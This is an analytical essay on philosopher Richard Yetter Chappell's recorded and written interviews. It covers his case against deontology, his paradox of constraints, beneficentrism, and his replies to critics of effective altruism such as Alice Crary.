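# Richard Yetter Chappell's podcast interviews on utilitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism

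## The interviews and the ideas they assume

Richard Yetter Chappell is a philosopher who works mainly on ethics and teaches at the University of Miami, where he is an associate professor. He defends a broadly utilitarian view and belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the best ways of helping others and act on them. He finished his doctorate at Princeton in 2012 with a dissertation on consequentialism, then held posts at Pennsylvania, Bowling Green and York. Chappell's old York staff page, *Richard Yetter Chappell*, gives the details. Miami gave him tenure in 2022. He wrote *Parfit's Ethics*, a book on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, and is lead editor of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, according to VCU's *2024 Philosophy and Public Affairs Lecture* (2024), the notice for a public talk he gave in Virginia. He publishes much of his philosophy on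 blogs. He started Philosophy, et cetera in 2004 as a second-year undergraduate, wrote more than 2,000 posts there, and moved to a newsletter, Good Thoughts, in May 2022, as he recounts in *2022 in review* (2022).

### The terms

A listener needs to know a few terms to follow the interviews. Consequentialism is the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find a neighbour who needs driving to hospital. A consequentialist asks which choice leads to the better outcome. The promise matters only because breaking it would leave your friend waiting and perhaps make them trust you a little less next time.

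Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians are consequentialists who think an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, counting everyone's equally. If you have one painkiller left and the stranger in the next seat has a worse headache than you do, a utilitarian thinks you have more reason to give the stranger the painkiller than to take it yourself, since your headache gets no extra weight for being yours.

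Deontology is the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. If a rich colleague left his wallet on his desk, you could take twenty pounds he would never miss and give it to a food bank. A deontologist can grant that the money would do more good there and still hold that you must not take it. Most utilitarians would also leave the wallet alone, because people who let themselves steal for good causes tend to do harm over time. Chappell thinks utilitarianism and moderate deontology are surprisingly hard to tell apart in real life.

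That is one reason philosophers argue over invented cases, where they can stipulate the consequences. Their favourite cases involve constraints, which are deontological rules against doing a certain kind of act even to prevent more acts of that kind. A constraint against killing, for example, forbids killing one innocent person even to prevent five other killings. In *Preference and Prevention*, Chappell (2022) uses this choice to build what he calls a new paradox of deontology.

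Effective altruism is the project, and the movement around it, of using evidence and reasoning to find and carry out the best ways of helping others. Someone with £500 to give away practises it on a small scale by comparing what several charities achieve per pound, rather than just choosing the one with the most moving advertisement. On American public radio in December 2022, Chappell described the idea as an attempt to "combine the head and the heart". The programme's web page, WBUR's *How the collapse of FTX put the effective altruism movement in jeopardy* (2022), misleadingly adds, in the station's own words, that you have to make a lot of money first in order to give it away. Some effective altruists do choose lucrative careers so that they can donate more, but the definition doesn't require it.

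A person can also meet the definition without being a utilitarian. Suppose a nurse gives £5,000 a year to charity and is choosing between one charity that saves a life for about £5,000 and another that saves a life for about £50,000 (the figures are invented). She picks the first because her money will save a life every year instead of one every ten years. She also believes she must never lie to a patient, even when a lie would leave everyone happier. And she pays for her daughter's music lessons with money that would do more good elsewhere, because she thinks parents are entitled to. Each of these beliefs conflicts with utilitarianism, because a utilitarian has to deny that the rule against lying or the parent's entitlement carries any moral weight of its own, but neither belief affects her choice of charity.

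Chappell makes the general point in a written interview, *Why Philosophy?* (2025). He argues that one can add constraints and prerogatives (permissions to favour one's own life and one's own people), but that they make little practical difference compared with how central helping others is. He calls the view that it should be central "beneficentrism". He is clearly right about which charity the nurse should pick, but it is less clear that he is right about how much she should give, since a generous enough prerogative could reduce the £5,000 to almost nothing.

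Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For example, a town council storing toxic waste might have to choose between cheap barrels that will leak in three hundred years and more expensive ones that will not. Few people would say that the families drinking the water then matter less because they were born later. Longtermists add that a very large number of people may live after us, so their interests should be among our top priorities when we decide what to work on. The obvious objection is cluelessness, the claim that we cannot tell whether our acts make the world better or worse in the long run.

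An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Humanity could not recover from either, as it can from an ordinary disaster. People can rebuild a city after a flood, but a pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. One need not be a longtermist to want to prevent such a pandemic, because it would kill everyone now alive.

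### The recordings

Chappell has discussed these subjects in at least six recordings. The earliest is a debate on utilitarianism with Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado who rejects the theory. In *Utilitarianism Debate with Michael Huemer* (1 May 2022), Chappell identifies two points of dispute, which are which intuitions deserve the most weight and what it means to call an act wrong.

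The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX prompted the next interview, on the radio programme On Point. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become the best-known donor to effective altruism. Chappell spoke as an insider. "I hope we recover from it," WBUR quotes him as saying, and he went on to argue that a donor's misconduct does not make helping people in need any less important. He had a professional stake as well as a personal one, since a grant from Longview Philanthropy was paying for his year away from teaching, partly so that he could work on utilitarianism.net and the blog.

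He was also a guest on *Effective Altruism and its Critics*, an episode of the philosophy programme Hi-Phi Nation in which defenders and opponents of the movement try to persuade a man called Curtis where to donate. The arguments range from saving the most lives wherever they are to preventing extinction through pandemics, nuclear war or an AI takeover. The listing is undated, but its mention of scandals around the movement's biggest donor places the episode after the fall of FTX in November 2022. It also doesn't attribute the arguments to particular speakers, so it isn't evidence that Chappell made the one about extinction.

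Chappell appeared on the philosopher Walter Veit's podcast in January 2024. In *Walter Veit interviews Richard Yetter Chappell* (2024), Veit described the subject as the common criticisms of effective altruism. The episode, "Why Not Effective Altruism?", has the same title as a paper Chappell published that year in *Public Affairs Quarterly*.

*#25* (2025), from the podcast From the Lotus World, has the widest range of announced topics of any of the interviews. It covers the relation between effective altruism and utilitarianism, longtermism, moral realism (the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks), personhood and academic philosophy. It is the only dated recording whose announcement lists longtermism as a topic.

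The remaining recording, *Chat With Richard Chappell*, is a video conversation with the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and also hosted the Huemer debate. It runs for 56 minutes and 19 seconds and concerns a book that Chappell was then writing. The chat is undated, but Adelstein's page links to a post on the new paradox of deontology that Chappell published on Good Thoughts in 2022, so the page cannot be older than that. The book may be *Beyond Right and Wrong*, which Chappell named as his current project in April 2025. In that case, 2024 or 2025 would be a reasonable guess for the date. But two other books of his came out in 2024, and Adelstein's description would fit either of them, so the chat could also date from 2023.

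| Date | Recording | Host | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 May 2022 | Debate with Michael Huemer | Matthew Adelstein | None listed; summary by Chappell |
| 21 December 2022 | On Point | WBUR, for public radio | None listed; two quotations online |
| After November 2022 | Hi-Phi Nation | Hi-Phi Nation | None listed |
| 24 January 2024 (posted) | Walter Veit Podcast, no. 13 | Walter Veit | None listed |
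| 28 May 2025 (posted) | From the Lotus World, no. 25 | Salvador | Yes |
| 2022 or later | *Chat With Richard Chappell* | Matthew Adelstein | Yes |

No recording from 2026 has come to light, which makes the Lotus World interview the latest with a firm date.

Chappell is not among the listed guests on Gus Docker's Utilitarian Podcast, though it might seem an obvious place to look for him. Docker's episode list has fourteen entries, from August 2020 to March 2022, with guests including Huemer and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Apple lists the show as *Utilitarian*, also with fourteen episodes. Searches for Chappell's podcast appearances have found no unlisted episode.

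Two further interviews belong with Chappell's writing because he answered the questions in writing. Céline Leboeuf published the first in her newsletter Why Philosophy? in April 2025. After answering a question about how he practises philosophy, Chappell adds a second answer in case she "meant the question to be one of methodology", which he would have been able to ask her in a recorded conversation. The novelist Tina Lee Forsee published the other, *Discussing ethical altruism and consequentialism vs. deontology*, in her newsletter Philosophy and Fiction. When Chappell reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that it "nicely captures some of my most distinctive ideas". He endorsed none of the recordings as strongly, and said only that he had found the Veit episode a fun discussion.

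### Spoken remarks and considered views

People talking without a script leave out qualifications, follow the host's framing and use the first word that comes to mind. On live radio, some weeks after the collapse, Chappell referred to "a donor that's a bad person who has made huge mistakes". The phrase is poor evidence of his theory of bad character, because he was responding to a news story and wanted to talk about the people who still needed help.

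An unscripted remark can show what a speaker thinks matters most, because he has only a few seconds to choose what to say. A twenty-page paper that answers every objection can obscure this. Chappell's best-documented remark from the Lotus World interview shows his emphasis clearly. He said that he likes utilitarianism but does not expect everyone to agree with it, whereas he does "kind of" expect people to agree with the core claims of effective altruism, which he thinks are "much harder to reasonably reject". The "kind of" is ordinary speech and supports no conclusion about how confident he is. The evidence that he ranks the two this way is about as strong as interview evidence gets, because he picked out this passage himself when he posted the interview, and seven weeks earlier he had made a similar point in writing, telling Leboeuf that beneficentrism is "much more ecumenical than utilitarianism".

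His account of the Huemer debate needs more care, because he was one of the two debaters and his summary goes beyond what happened. Chappell reports that Huemer trusted intuitions about particular cases over intuitions about general principles, then writes that he "would now suggest" that even the intuitions about cases favour utilitarianism. The word "now" implies that he may not have made this argument during the debate. The post is therefore excellent evidence of what he thought in May 2022, but weaker evidence of what he said to Huemer.

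Hosts' descriptions are even weaker evidence. They establish little beyond the topic, and hosts write them quickly. For example, the notes to the Walter Veit Podcast's *#13* label the links to Chappell's website and paper "Kevin's website" and "Kevin's paper".

It is therefore fair to attribute to an interview only what a quotation, a description or Chappell's own account ties to it, and to compare that with something he wrote on the same question at about the same time. The natural comparison for the Veit episode is the paper with the same title, which is nineteen pages long according to PhilPapers, an index of philosophy publications. The Lotus World interview is best compared with the answers to Leboeuf, and the Huemer debate with the blog posts of early 2022.

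Dates matter because Chappell has been publishing his thoughts since he was a student, and he doesn't stand by all of them. When he closed his old blog, he called its first couple of years "very undergrad-y" and said he would still defend much, but not all, of what came after. His most recent academic statement, the chapter "Consequentialism: Core and Expansion" in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, appeared in 2026 according to PhilPapers, later than any of the dated recordings. If the chapter and an interview disagree, he may have spoken loosely or changed his mind in between. The best way to tell is to check a text from the same months as the interview.

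## Utilitarianism and the case against deontology

Chappell begins his case against deontology by objecting to the order in which philosophers ask questions. They usually describe a case, such as a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and ask whether the act would be wrong. Chappell thinks they should first ask what to hope for. Tina Lee Forsee, introducing the written interview *Discussing ethical altruism and consequentialism vs. deontology*, gives his two questions as "What is fundamentally worth caring about? What should we do about it?" He recommends deciding which outcomes we morally ought to prefer, and only then working out which norms and ways of thinking would help bring them about.

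Chappell calls judgements about what we should prefer "telic" and judgements about what someone ought to do "deontic". He puts telic judgements first because he thinks every deontic judgement combines a goal with a view about how people should make decisions. In the surgeon's case, the utilitarian goal is that more patients live. To conclude that the surgeon should kill, we must also accept what he calls naive instrumentalism, the view that people should do whatever seems superficially likely to achieve their goals. He rejects that view because people are fallible and biased. A surgeon who thinks a murder would be beneficial has probably overlooked something, such as the patients who will avoid hospitals once they hear about it.

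This is a good answer about real surgeons. It helps less with the surgeon in the thought experiment, who knows for certain that nobody will find out and that the five will live. A utilitarian has to say that we should hope this surgeon kills the patient, and many people find that appalling too. So Chappell goes too far when he calls utilitarianism's claims about what to prefer "entirely commonsensical".

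Chappell knows that most philosophers disagree with him about common sense, though they don't agree on deontology either. A commenter on his 2022 post *New substack on utilitarian ethics* cited a survey in which 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

The same post refers readers to Chappell's debate with Michael Huemer, who put most trust in intuitions about particular cases. Chappell can appeal to such intuitions too by asking what we should hope for in a particular case. For example, he can ask someone which ending to the surgeon's story they would rather hear. But Huemer could reply that he is at least as sure that the killing is wrong, and changing the question doesn't settle which intuition to reject.

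### Normativity and moral realism

When Chappell posted his From the Lotus World interview, he listed "simplifying normativity" among its topics, and the episode's title mentions moral realism. Normative claims are about what we ought, or have reason, to do, believe or feel. "You shouldn't touch the kettle" is a normative claim, unlike "the kettle is hot". Chappell quoted only one remark from the interview, and it is about effective altruism, so his writing is a better guide to his views on normativity.

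In *Fittingness*, Chappell (2012) argued for treating a single normative concept as basic, and for making that concept fittingness rather than value. An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, so fear fits a charging dog but not a sleeping one. He draws on an account of value on which a good outcome is one that it is fitting to desire, which helps explain why he would begin ethics by asking what is worth caring about. He also argued that even consequentialists shouldn't define "right" in terms of "good". A deontologist who calls a beneficial killing wrong is therefore not misusing the word, even if Chappell thinks she is mistaken.

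A moral realist would say that if everyone came to approve of torturing cats, everyone would be mistaken. In May 2022 Chappell was planning a blog series on non-naturalism, a form of realism on which moral truths are not among the facts that the natural sciences study. He told Forsee that some people can come to know the answer to any philosophical question but may never persuade the rest, because several worldviews are internally coherent. He thinks you can only argue someone out of a view by showing that premises they accept lead to a conclusion they deny, and he tries to do this to deontologists with his new paradox.

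### The new paradox

The page for *Chat With Richard Chappell* links to this argument, and the link is the best clue on the page to what Chappell and Matthew Adelstein discussed about the book in progress. It doesn't show how Chappell put the argument aloud.

Chappell published a first written version as *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020). He then set out the premises in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), an excerpt from a draft of "Preference and Prevention". The journal Free & Equal (2025) announced the finished paper in June.

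*Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016) credits the older paradox to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler: if murder is so terrible, why shouldn't we commit one to prevent five? Deontologists can answer that each of us has a special responsibility for our own acts. But in his own paradox, Chappell grants them that one killing can be worse than five and looks for a contradiction later in the argument.

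Suppose five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent person. A sixth agent, whom Chappell calls Protagonist, can stop them only by killing another innocent person himself. There are three outcomes to compare:

- Five Killings: Protagonist does nothing, and the five victims die.
- One Killing to Prevent Five: Protagonist kills one person, and this stops the other murders.
- Failed Prevention: Protagonist kills one person, but the murderers go ahead anyway, so six people die.

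The argument then runs as follows.

1. An agent who can choose between a wrong act and a permissible one should prefer the permissible one.
2. Bystanders should generally have the same preference. With premise 1 and a constraint against killing, this means that everyone should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
3. One Killing to Prevent Five is far preferable to Failed Prevention, because it matters greatly whether five people are murdered.
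4. It follows that Five Killings is far preferable to Failed Prevention.
5. But Failed Prevention contains only one more killing than Five Killings, so Five Killings is not far preferable to it.

The last two steps contradict each other. Here, one outcome is "far preferable" to another if the difference between them matters more than one additional ordinary murder would.

Numbers make the problem easier to see, though Chappell doesn't assume that wrongs can be added up this way. If each ordinary murder scores −1, Five Killings scores −5 and Failed Prevention −6. The deontologist must score One Killing to Prevent Five below −5, and everyone must score it above −6. The successful and failed rescues then differ by less than the score for one murder, although five more people die when the rescue fails.

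### Can a deontologist escape?

Premise 3 is very hard to deny, because Failed Prevention contains everything objectionable about the successful rescue, plus five murders that benefit no one. One reader of the 2021 post objected that Protagonist acts equally wrongly in both cases. Chappell replied that this could be true and that we should still care which case happens. If two drunk drivers drive equally badly and only one hits a child, that difference still matters enormously.

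The philosopher Kieran Setiya, who accepts constraints, argued in 2018 that "the damage has been done" once five people are going to die unless someone wrongly kills a sixth. Chappell answers that saving the five would then achieve little. If that were so, a hostage's family would have little reason to celebrate her release, which can't be right.

Step 5 looks weaker, because a deontologist might say that killing someone as a means is much worse than ordinary murder. Failed Prevention could then be far worse than Five Killings despite adding only one death. Chappell answers this objection with a fourth case, Six Killings, in which Protagonist doesn't try to save anyone and murders his victim for no good reason, as the other five murderers do. Six Killings is surely no better than Failed Prevention, where he at least meant well. Yet Six Killings is worse than Five Killings by exactly one ordinary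 murder, so Failed Prevention can't be worse than Five Killings by more than that.

The argument also assumes that all these preferences belong on one scale. A deontologist could say that we prefer Five Killings when we are thinking about what Protagonist should choose, but that we compare the two rescues on the assumption that he has already killed. Preferences formed for different purposes might not combine into a single ranking. Still, someone who learned that one of the three outcomes had happened, but not which, would have to hope for something, and Chappell could ask which outcome they would hope for.

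Deontologists do better to attack the start of the argument, by saying that a constraint governs what Protagonist may do but implies nothing about what he or anyone else should prefer. Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) hold a view of this kind in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*. On their view, as Chappell reports it, killing one person to save five can be wrong even though we should hope to do it, and it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to care more about having followed reason than about the additional lives. The philosopher Chris Howard argues that our reasons not to kill come from the value of particular people, not from the value of outcomes, and so needn't correspond to any preference between outcomes.

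Chappell answers in *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021) that constraints would then not really matter. He compares Protagonist to a dieter, who can be tempted by a chocolate cake and still want, on balance, to keep to the diet. But a dieter who thinks that eating the cake would be better all things considered no longer thinks the diet is worth keeping. Similarly, if Protagonist should on balance want to kill, calling the killing "wrong" is no more of a threat to utilitarians than calling it dishonourable, when everyone agrees that honour as such doesn't matter. He adds, against Howard, that deontologists can derive their preferences from their reasons for acting.

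I find no easy way around this for Protagonist himself, who would otherwise have to refuse to kill while hoping that his resolve fails.

A Kantian can still resist this argument. One commenter on the post argued that to matter morally is just to be obligatory, and that our wish for fewer deaths comes from a natural love of others, which has no authority over obligation. A Kantian who takes this view must accept that wanting five strangers to live is not, in itself, a moral concern.

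Premise 2 is more vulnerable, because Protagonist may have reasons that bystanders don't share. In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) bases constraints on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. Only Protagonist has that relation to the person he would kill, so a bystander could accept the constraint and still hope that he breaks it.

Chappell tries to make this attitude look absurd in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Ard, a deontologist who thinks constraints concern only the agent, shouts "Push!" from below. When the agent tells Ard to do it himself, Ard says he mustn't, because it would be wrong. Another deontologist, Anders, wants nobody to break the constraint and might tackle the agent to stop the push. Chappell thinks both are misguided but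 finds Anders more principled.

Ard's shouting makes him look worse, but he could quietly hope that the five survive. A reader gave Chappell a harder case. Six killers each want to kill someone for fun, but if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. The sixth killing is plainly wrong, yet it seems that a bystander should prefer it to the other five. Chappell agreed that this was intuitive and said he wasn't immediately sure how to reconcile it with his view of what deontologists should say elsewhere. The case is a problem for premise 2, because the killer has a permissible alternative and bystanders should still hope that he doesn't take it.

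The conclusion of "Preference and Prevention" has narrowed over time. In the abstract for a talk in October 2022, Chappell concluded that we must reject constraints. The summary that Free & Equal published in 2025 says only that people who accept constraints for themselves can't always want others to do so, if they care enough about others. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell says the paper refutes only "robust" deontology, whose supporters want everyone to respect constraints, and not the "quiet" kind. Almost every deontologist who had sent him comments, including every critical referee, ended up endorsing the quiet view. One journal rejected the paper as "uninteresting" on the grounds that no contemporary deontologist held the robust view.

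In his answers to Forsee, Chappell says that quiet deontologists have to accept "the curse of deontology", meaning that they should often hope other people act wrongly. He imagines a robot that will push the man off the footbridge if most onlookers vote for it, where the onlookers are one utilitarian and several quiet deontologists. Chappell thinks the deontologists should abstain, because they want the robot to push but don't want to be complicit. He similarly says that in public policy, quiet deontologists shouldn't obstruct kidney markets or trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

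The paradox alone does not establish the policy conclusion. A quiet deontologist may oppose kidney markets because she expects poor sellers to suffer, which is a worry about outcomes. She may also want most people to believe in constraints because people who feel free to break them for good causes often do harm. The paradox gives her no reason to revise either prediction.

### People as containers of value

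Deontologists, in turn, object that utilitarians treat people as mere containers of value. A wine collector cares about the wine and would happily pour it into different bottles. If only total well-being matters, people seem to matter only in the way the bottles do. Philosophers also express this objection by saying that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons.

In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Chappell accepts that crude forms of utilitarianism are open to this objection, but he thinks a version he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism avoids it. A token is an individual thing rather than a kind of thing, so two £20 notes are two tokens of one type. On Chappell's view, each person's welfare is a separate final value, worth caring about for its own sake and not just as part of a total.

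Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally sick children. On the crude view, she should be as indifferent as if she were choosing between two £20 notes, since total welfare is the same either way. On Chappell's view, she may save either child but has reason to grieve for the other, because that child's welfare mattered separately and nothing has replaced it.

Token-pluralism convincingly answers the charge that utilitarians must care about the total instead of the people. It is a weaker answer to someone who objects to the trade-offs themselves, because a token-pluralist can still think that benefits to five patients justify killing a sixth, who gets none of them, and needs another argument to defend that.

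The published descriptions of Chappell's recorded interviews don't mention the objection, and neither do his written answers to Forsee. The Lotus World episode covered personhood, but that usually means what makes someone a person, not how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

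## Effective altruism without a commitment to utilitarianism

Chappell doesn't think anyone has to settle the dispute about constraints before taking up effective altruism. When he called utilitarianism controversial on From the Lotus World, he added that he did expect people to accept the movement's core claims. The passage he quoted from the interview doesn't list them. The clearest list comes from Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, a paper he finished eighteen months before the interview appeared. He makes three claims there:

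- All else equal, it is better to do more good than less, so we should generally try to do more with whatever money, time and effort we spend on helping.
- We should choose between causes by following the evidence, with no prior loyalty to any of them.
- Taking part in some version of this project is good, and morally better than not taking part.

The last claim is limited. Chappell doesn't say that anyone is obliged to take part, and because he says only "some version," he needn't defend everything existing effective altruists do.

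He is less clear about which claims belong to the core. Early in the paper he says that everyone should accept the movement's core moral claims about ranking good causes, choosing a lucrative career to donate more, billionaire philanthropy and longtermism. In the conclusion he allows that a reader could reject the ideas about careers and longtermism and still embrace the core. The Lotus remark is much more plausible if he meant the shorter list, since reasonable people often reject longtermism.

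### Beneficentrism

Chappell thinks beneficentrism is the moral view that drives effective altruism. He coined the word in a 2022 blog post, where he argued that everyone's well-being matters a great deal and that improving it should be one of a person's "central life projects". In the paper he calls it "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". He makes a bolder claim in his answers to Leboeuf, placing it at the heart of "any decent moral outlook, however pluralistic".

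Suppose Maya, an accountant, earns $80,000 a year and gives $8,000 of it to a malaria charity. Chappell puts the cost of saving a child's life through the best such charities at about $5,000, so Maya saves roughly eight children every five years. She keeps a promise to help her brother move house on Saturday, although she could work overtime instead and donate the pay. She also spends $3,000 a year on her son's swimming club.

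A utilitarian could approve of all this, but only if it had the best results. Maya thinks that breaking a promise is wrong even when it would do more good, and she wouldn't break hers to stop two strangers from breaking theirs. Beneficentrism lets her accept that constraint. Utilitarians may keep their promises almost as reliably as she does. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) treats commonsense constraints as guardrails against faulty calculation, according to an AI-generated abstract of the post.

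The swimming club is harder for a utilitarian to justify, since the fees would save three children over five years. A utilitarian would need to show that parents who cut back this far end up doing less good, perhaps because they burn out. Maya can just say that her son has a special claim on her. But Chappell thinks beneficence itself should be impartial, so when she decides which charity gets her $8,000, she shouldn't favour a sick child because the child lives on her street.

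In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025), the journalist Matt Yglesias credits beneficentrism with removing "95 percent of what trips people up about utilitarianism", because it lets people care more about their families and fellow citizens. But Yglesias already leans towards consequentialism, so the philosophy blogger Amod Lele's response is a better test of its appeal. Lele considered beneficentrism at Chappell's invitation, but *In defence of moral laxity* (2024) expresses misgivings and argues for a relatively strong partiality instead.

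Utilitarians and beneficentrists also differ over how much Maya should give. A second $8,000 a year would save another eight children in five years, and a utilitarian who thinks we must always do our best would say she has to give it. Chappell says only that giving more would be better. He told Leboeuf that he is struck by people who infer from our having no obligation to maximise the good that we have no reason to do more of it. Maya has a reason to give the second $8,000 even if nobody should blame her for keeping it.

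Chappell is stricter about where people give than about how much. Maya could move her $8,000 from a weak charity to a strong one without spending any more, so she has less of an excuse for a wasteful choice than for not giving more. Still, he wouldn't generally criticise someone for supporting an excellent cause that wasn't the best.

Chappell deliberately leaves "central" very vague. When a reader asked whether half an hour of volunteering a week would be enough, he replied that the vagueness was intentional and that more was better. This is a sensible way to encourage people, but it also makes the view easy to agree with, because someone who helps at a soup kitchen twice a year can sincerely say that she cares about the general welfare.

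### The common criticisms

The notes for the Walter Veit Podcast episode link to Chappell's post about the paper but don't list the criticisms he discussed with Veit. Without a transcript, there is no way to tell whether he conceded more to the critics in the interview than in the paper, or went further. In the paper, he addresses the criticisms one at a time.

Some people dislike being told which good cause to support. Chappell answers that advice needn't imply blame. If a retired teacher offers to spend every Sunday either tutoring or driving patients to hospital, she deserves praise whichever she picks, and she can still want to know which would help more.

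Others worry that effective altruists favour whatever they can measure. A trial can show how many lives bed nets save, but not how much good a revolution would do. Chappell replies that anyone trying to do the most good has to correct for this bias, and that effective altruists already fund work against human extinction, whose value they can't measure either. He also argues that if the total evidence suggests campaigning for systemic change would probably do more good, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for calling it better.

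A third group gives priority to injustice close to home. An American might think it more important to protect her compatriots from racism than to protect Nigerians from malaria, even if fighting malaria would do more for people's well-being. Chappell suggests that she could meet her special obligations first and then turn to effective altruism, provided those obligations are limited. He finds the utilitarian answer more appealing but says he can't settle the dispute. This is a large concession, because someone who thinks she owes all her spare money to justice at home will have none left for malaria. In the 9 May 2023 episode of Hi-Phi Nation, on which Chappell was a guest, a critic argued only that local giving can also be good, which Chappell can easily accept.

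Chappell's answer to the objection about abandoning people is less convincing. Mark Goldring, the head of Oxfam GB, had objected that a charity that looked only at cost would educate children in Bangladesh and abandon those in South Sudan, where schooling costs more. Chappell imagines that the same budget could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without help, and he thinks individuals matter, not national groups. But Goldring was worried about excluding the people who most need help. If the South Sudanese children are much worse off, a year of school may matter more for each of them. It would have to matter more than ten times as much to reverse the result in Chappell's example, though less would be enough if the gap in costs were smaller. Chappell acknowledges in a footnote that critics could develop an interesting objection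 based on fairness.

He also suggests that some critics find effective altruism inconvenient, since well-paid academics would rather say the right things than give money. That may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong. Chappell's motives could be questioned too, since he belongs to the movement he is defending, but that wouldn't show that he is wrong either.

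Chappell's career example is a cosmetic surgeon who donates enough to do more good than a family doctor. Helping people indirectly is still helping them, so we have a moral reason to prefer the better-paid of two permissible jobs if we would give away the difference. He excludes hitmen and drug dealers, and calls such cases a distraction. He is right about surgeons, but a trader who has to decide whether a lucrative scheme is aggressive or dishonest needs more guidance than he gives.

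He makes a similar argument about billionaires. They exist, so we should want them to spend their money well, and we can want this while campaigning for a more equal economy. This answers people who object to advising billionaires at all, but not those who worry that a movement with a few huge donors will start to think like those donors. Chappell mentions that worry in a footnote and sets it aside as beyond the paper's scope.

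### Crary's objection

The philosopher Alice Crary, of the New School for Social Research, objects to effective altruism's core claims. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary (2021) sets aside whether effective altruists have to be consequentialists, because she sees a deeper fault. Effective altruists assume that we can stand back from our own attachments, look at the world from no particular point of view, and judge which option does the most good. Crary thinks we can't see what matters morally from such a detached standpoint.

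Crary draws on a group of Oxford philosophers that included Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. She holds that recognising values takes a developed moral sensibility, and that acting rightly means responding justly to the situation. This can call for benevolence, but also for other things, such as giving people what they are owed. If an examiner could quietly pass a failing student, delighting the student and harming nobody, a utilitarian who favours the honest mark would have to point to some further benefit, such as trust in exams. Crary would say that the situation called for honesty, and that an examiner who gives the honest mark has not brought about a morally worse result in any sense. If she is right, there is no such thing as "the most good" apart from the particular virtues, and we can't use it to rank a malaria charity against a campaign for justice.

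Crary connects this with how the movement spends money on animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities on effective altruist principles, gave its top two ratings to nine organisations in 2019. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. She fears that such reforms could help the industry survive. Effective altruists usually reply that they can learn to measure political campaigns better. Crary thinks this does not answer her criticism, because the work of changing a society's norms does not produce effects that a neutral observer could add up. She calls the movement a case of moral corruption because, in her view, it owes its success to working comfortably within the economic system that causes much of the suffering.

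Chappell's dilemma about systemic change doesn't answer this objection, because he assumes that we can compare a revolution and a bed net by how much good we expect from each, which Crary denies. But he could make a more modest reply. Crary accepts that acting rightly sometimes means aiming at other people's well-being. Maya does this when she chooses between two malaria charities, and a benevolent person would surely care whether her money saved one child or five. In *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics*, Chappell (2024) asks readers to imagine a virtue ethicist with beneficentric concerns, and nothing in Crary's argument rules such a person out. Her objection is much stronger against comparisons between very different causes, which effective altruists also need to make.

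Chappell has been harsher about Crary than this modest reply requires. In *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement*, an undated post, he says he once asked her whether she saw any moral risk in discouraging effective altruism while children die of malaria, and that she refused to engage seriously. The post gives only his side of the exchange. His *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection Crary co-edited, makes the fairer complaint that the contributors describe activists who lost out on grants but never seriously weigh those losses against the gains to others. In the paper he even says that the movement's political opponents have "very likely caused the deaths of a great many children". He has evidence for the $5,000 figure, but offers none that the critics have stopped anyone from donating.

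### The link with utilitarianism

Other critics attack the movement by attacking utilitarianism. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) begins with a blog post in which Matthew Adelstein, who spoke with Chappell in the video chat, argues that insects matter more than people. Smith presents the post as one of the movement's more far-out ideas and uses it to argue against utilitarianism. His other examples are standard, such as a society in which millions live in bliss because one person is perpetually tortured.

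These are serious problems for utilitarians. Maya can avoid them because she never said that the greater total always wins, so she can refuse to torture anyone for the sake of the millions. Smith doesn't argue that effective altruists have to be utilitarians. He links the two through Adelstein, who had added a note to his post saying that most effective altruists and most utilitarians disagree with him about insects.

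*Why I am not an effective altruist*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, makes the charge more directly. It traces the movement's origins to utilitarianism and compares utilitarian reasoning to a poison that effective altruists can only dilute. Beneficentrism certainly looks like a dilution. Chappell replies that he would be satisfied if more people accepted and acted on the diluted view, and that the movement's recommendations don't require anything stronger. The second claim can be checked against the movement's actual priorities, four of which he lists in the paper.

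| Priority | What a beneficentrist must also believe |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | Distant strangers matter about as much as nearby ones when we give to charity, and the estimates of cost per life are roughly right |
| Animal welfare | Animals' suffering matters enough to compete with human needs, and campaigns can reduce it |
| Pandemics and AI | The risks are substantial, and donors can reduce them without doing more harm than good |
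| Building the movement | The other priorities deserve more money, and new members will direct it well |

One can believe any of these things without being a utilitarian, so Chappell is right that the priorities are logically independent of utilitarianism. But beneficentrism doesn't imply them either, and he argues for some much more fully than for others.

Chappell's argument is strongest on global health. He cites the charity evaluator GiveWell for the cost of saving a life, and notes that the funder Open Philanthropy alone passed it $350 million in 2022. At $5,000 a life, that would save about 70,000 people. He mostly trusts his readers to agree that a child's death matters just as much when it happens overseas, which will not persuade someone who shares Lele's partiality.

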